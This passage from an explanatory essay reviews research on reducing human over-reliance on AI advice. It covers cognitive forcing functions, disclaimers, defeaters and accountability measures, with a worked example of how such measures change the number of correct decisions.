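Zana Buçinca and colleagues applied forcing functions to AI advice in an influential 2021 experiment and found that they reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's recommendations did. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. An employer who introduces such a design can expect staff to look for ways around it, such as typing "OK"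 as the reason for every decision.

Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly those who do not enjoy effortful thinking. A forced pause can help people who would find the error if they thought about it, but nobody can establish whether a patient will become violent by thinking harder.

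Raees and Papangelis found that other measures didn't consistently work either. Of the studies they classified by outcome, seven reported that a measure improved appropriate reliance, five reported that a measure worsened it, and six reported no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used novices, so professionals might respond differently.

Bo and colleagues' study is one of the few to directly compare a warning with something like cognitive forcing. On the logic questions, people who had to work out the AI's conclusion for themselves followed wrong advice less often than people who read the disclaimer, but they also followed correct advice less often.

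Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the person. Suppose the AI is right in 200 of 300 disagreements and the person's first answer is right in the other 100. At the rates in the experiment, people would end up with 176 correct answers with plain advice, 179 if they had to work out the conclusion themselves, and 198 with the disclaimer. These figures rest on only two logic questions, so they don't establish a general ranking. They show that a measure can prevent a third of the errors people make when the advice is wrong and still barely change the total number of correct answers.

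Blanchard and colleagues also report that people in some groups became more confident after following bad advice or rejecting good advice. Someone who has worked through a flawed argument may be more confident in its conclusion than someone who only read it.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two other sources of friction. One is a "reflection machine", meant to make operators think about their decision, and the other is "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the output. A defeater could be more useful than a pause if it shows the operator what might be wrong with this particular output. It would then work like the descriptions of typical AI errors that Cabrera and colleagues tested with some success, and like them, it would require somebody to know where the AI fails.

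### Holding people to account

Operators might use a warning better if they had a stronger reason to be accurate. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students held accountable for their overall performance or decision accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. This is among the better results for any remedy because both kinds of error fell.

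In Mosier and colleagues' 1998 study, by contrast, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people already. Most professional pilots probably feel responsible for their aircraft anyway, so an experiment would add little to that feeling. Neither experiment compared accountability with a warning.

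Motivation is only one of Wilson and Brekke's conditions, and people can be motivated without meeting the others. In another of the phone-book experiments, Wilson and colleagues offered 58 students a chance to win dinner for two by giving the most accurate answer. The prize did not reduce anchoring, but it did make students think they were less influenced than other people.

Rewards can improve accuracy and still leave people too ready to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found the effect in its title even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded. One of its studies, with 310 participants, compared people who could ask for AI advice with people who could not. The advice was always wrong, but people who could ask for it were still less willing to withhold an answer. In a later study, stakes increased the number of correct answers. But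 a person who sees a plausible answer on the screen may not feel uncertain, and then a penalty for guessing would not discourage them from answering.

Accountability also needs to cover needless responses to alarms as well as failures to respond to real ones. Controllers who must explain only the alarms they ignore will respond to nearly all of them. That is sensible if a miss would be a disaster, but otherwise it wastes their time.
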